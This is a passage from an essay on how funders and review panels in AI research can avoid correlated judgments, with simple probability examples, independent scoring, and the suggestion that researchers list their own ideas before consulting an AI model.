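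Separate funders can achieve something similar without anyone deciding on the shares. Suppose each funder judges A better than B 70% of the time and puts all its money in whichever it prefers. If one funder controls all 100 places, the field averages 43 units. If five funders control 20 places each and judge independently, the average rises to 65. But if the five use the same rubric and advisers, they will make the same choice, and the average stays at 43.

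Independent decisions carry a serious risk when a project could do harm. If each of five funders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will approve it. Funders could agree that any of them may veto a project with serious risks, but then one overcautious funder could stop useful work everywhere. It may be better for funders to share information about possible harms but judge independently how promising a project is.

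The same distinction helps within a panel. Reviewers can first share facts, such as whether somebody has already tried an idea, then write down their scores before they hear anyone else's. They can correct misunderstandings in discussion afterwards, and the first scores show where they disagreed. This takes longer, and reviewers may waste effort on a proposal that a colleague could have ruled out in a minute. But it lets a funder notice an idea that two people rated very highly and three rated poorly. An average would hide such an idea, as the averages in O'Brien's survey may have done with research on features and circuits inside models.

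Researchers can treat AI advice in the same way and list their own ideas before they ask a model. They can also give the model material that other people don't have, such as notes on their failed experiments. A team that does this will sometimes spend a day on an idea that a model would have rejected immediately.

Funders and research groups could also reduce overshooting by publishing their planned work along with their current work. A student who sees that four groups are about to hire for a neglected topic can look elsewhere. Companies may not want rivals to know their plans, but even a rough number of planned positions in each direction would be more useful than last year's headcount.
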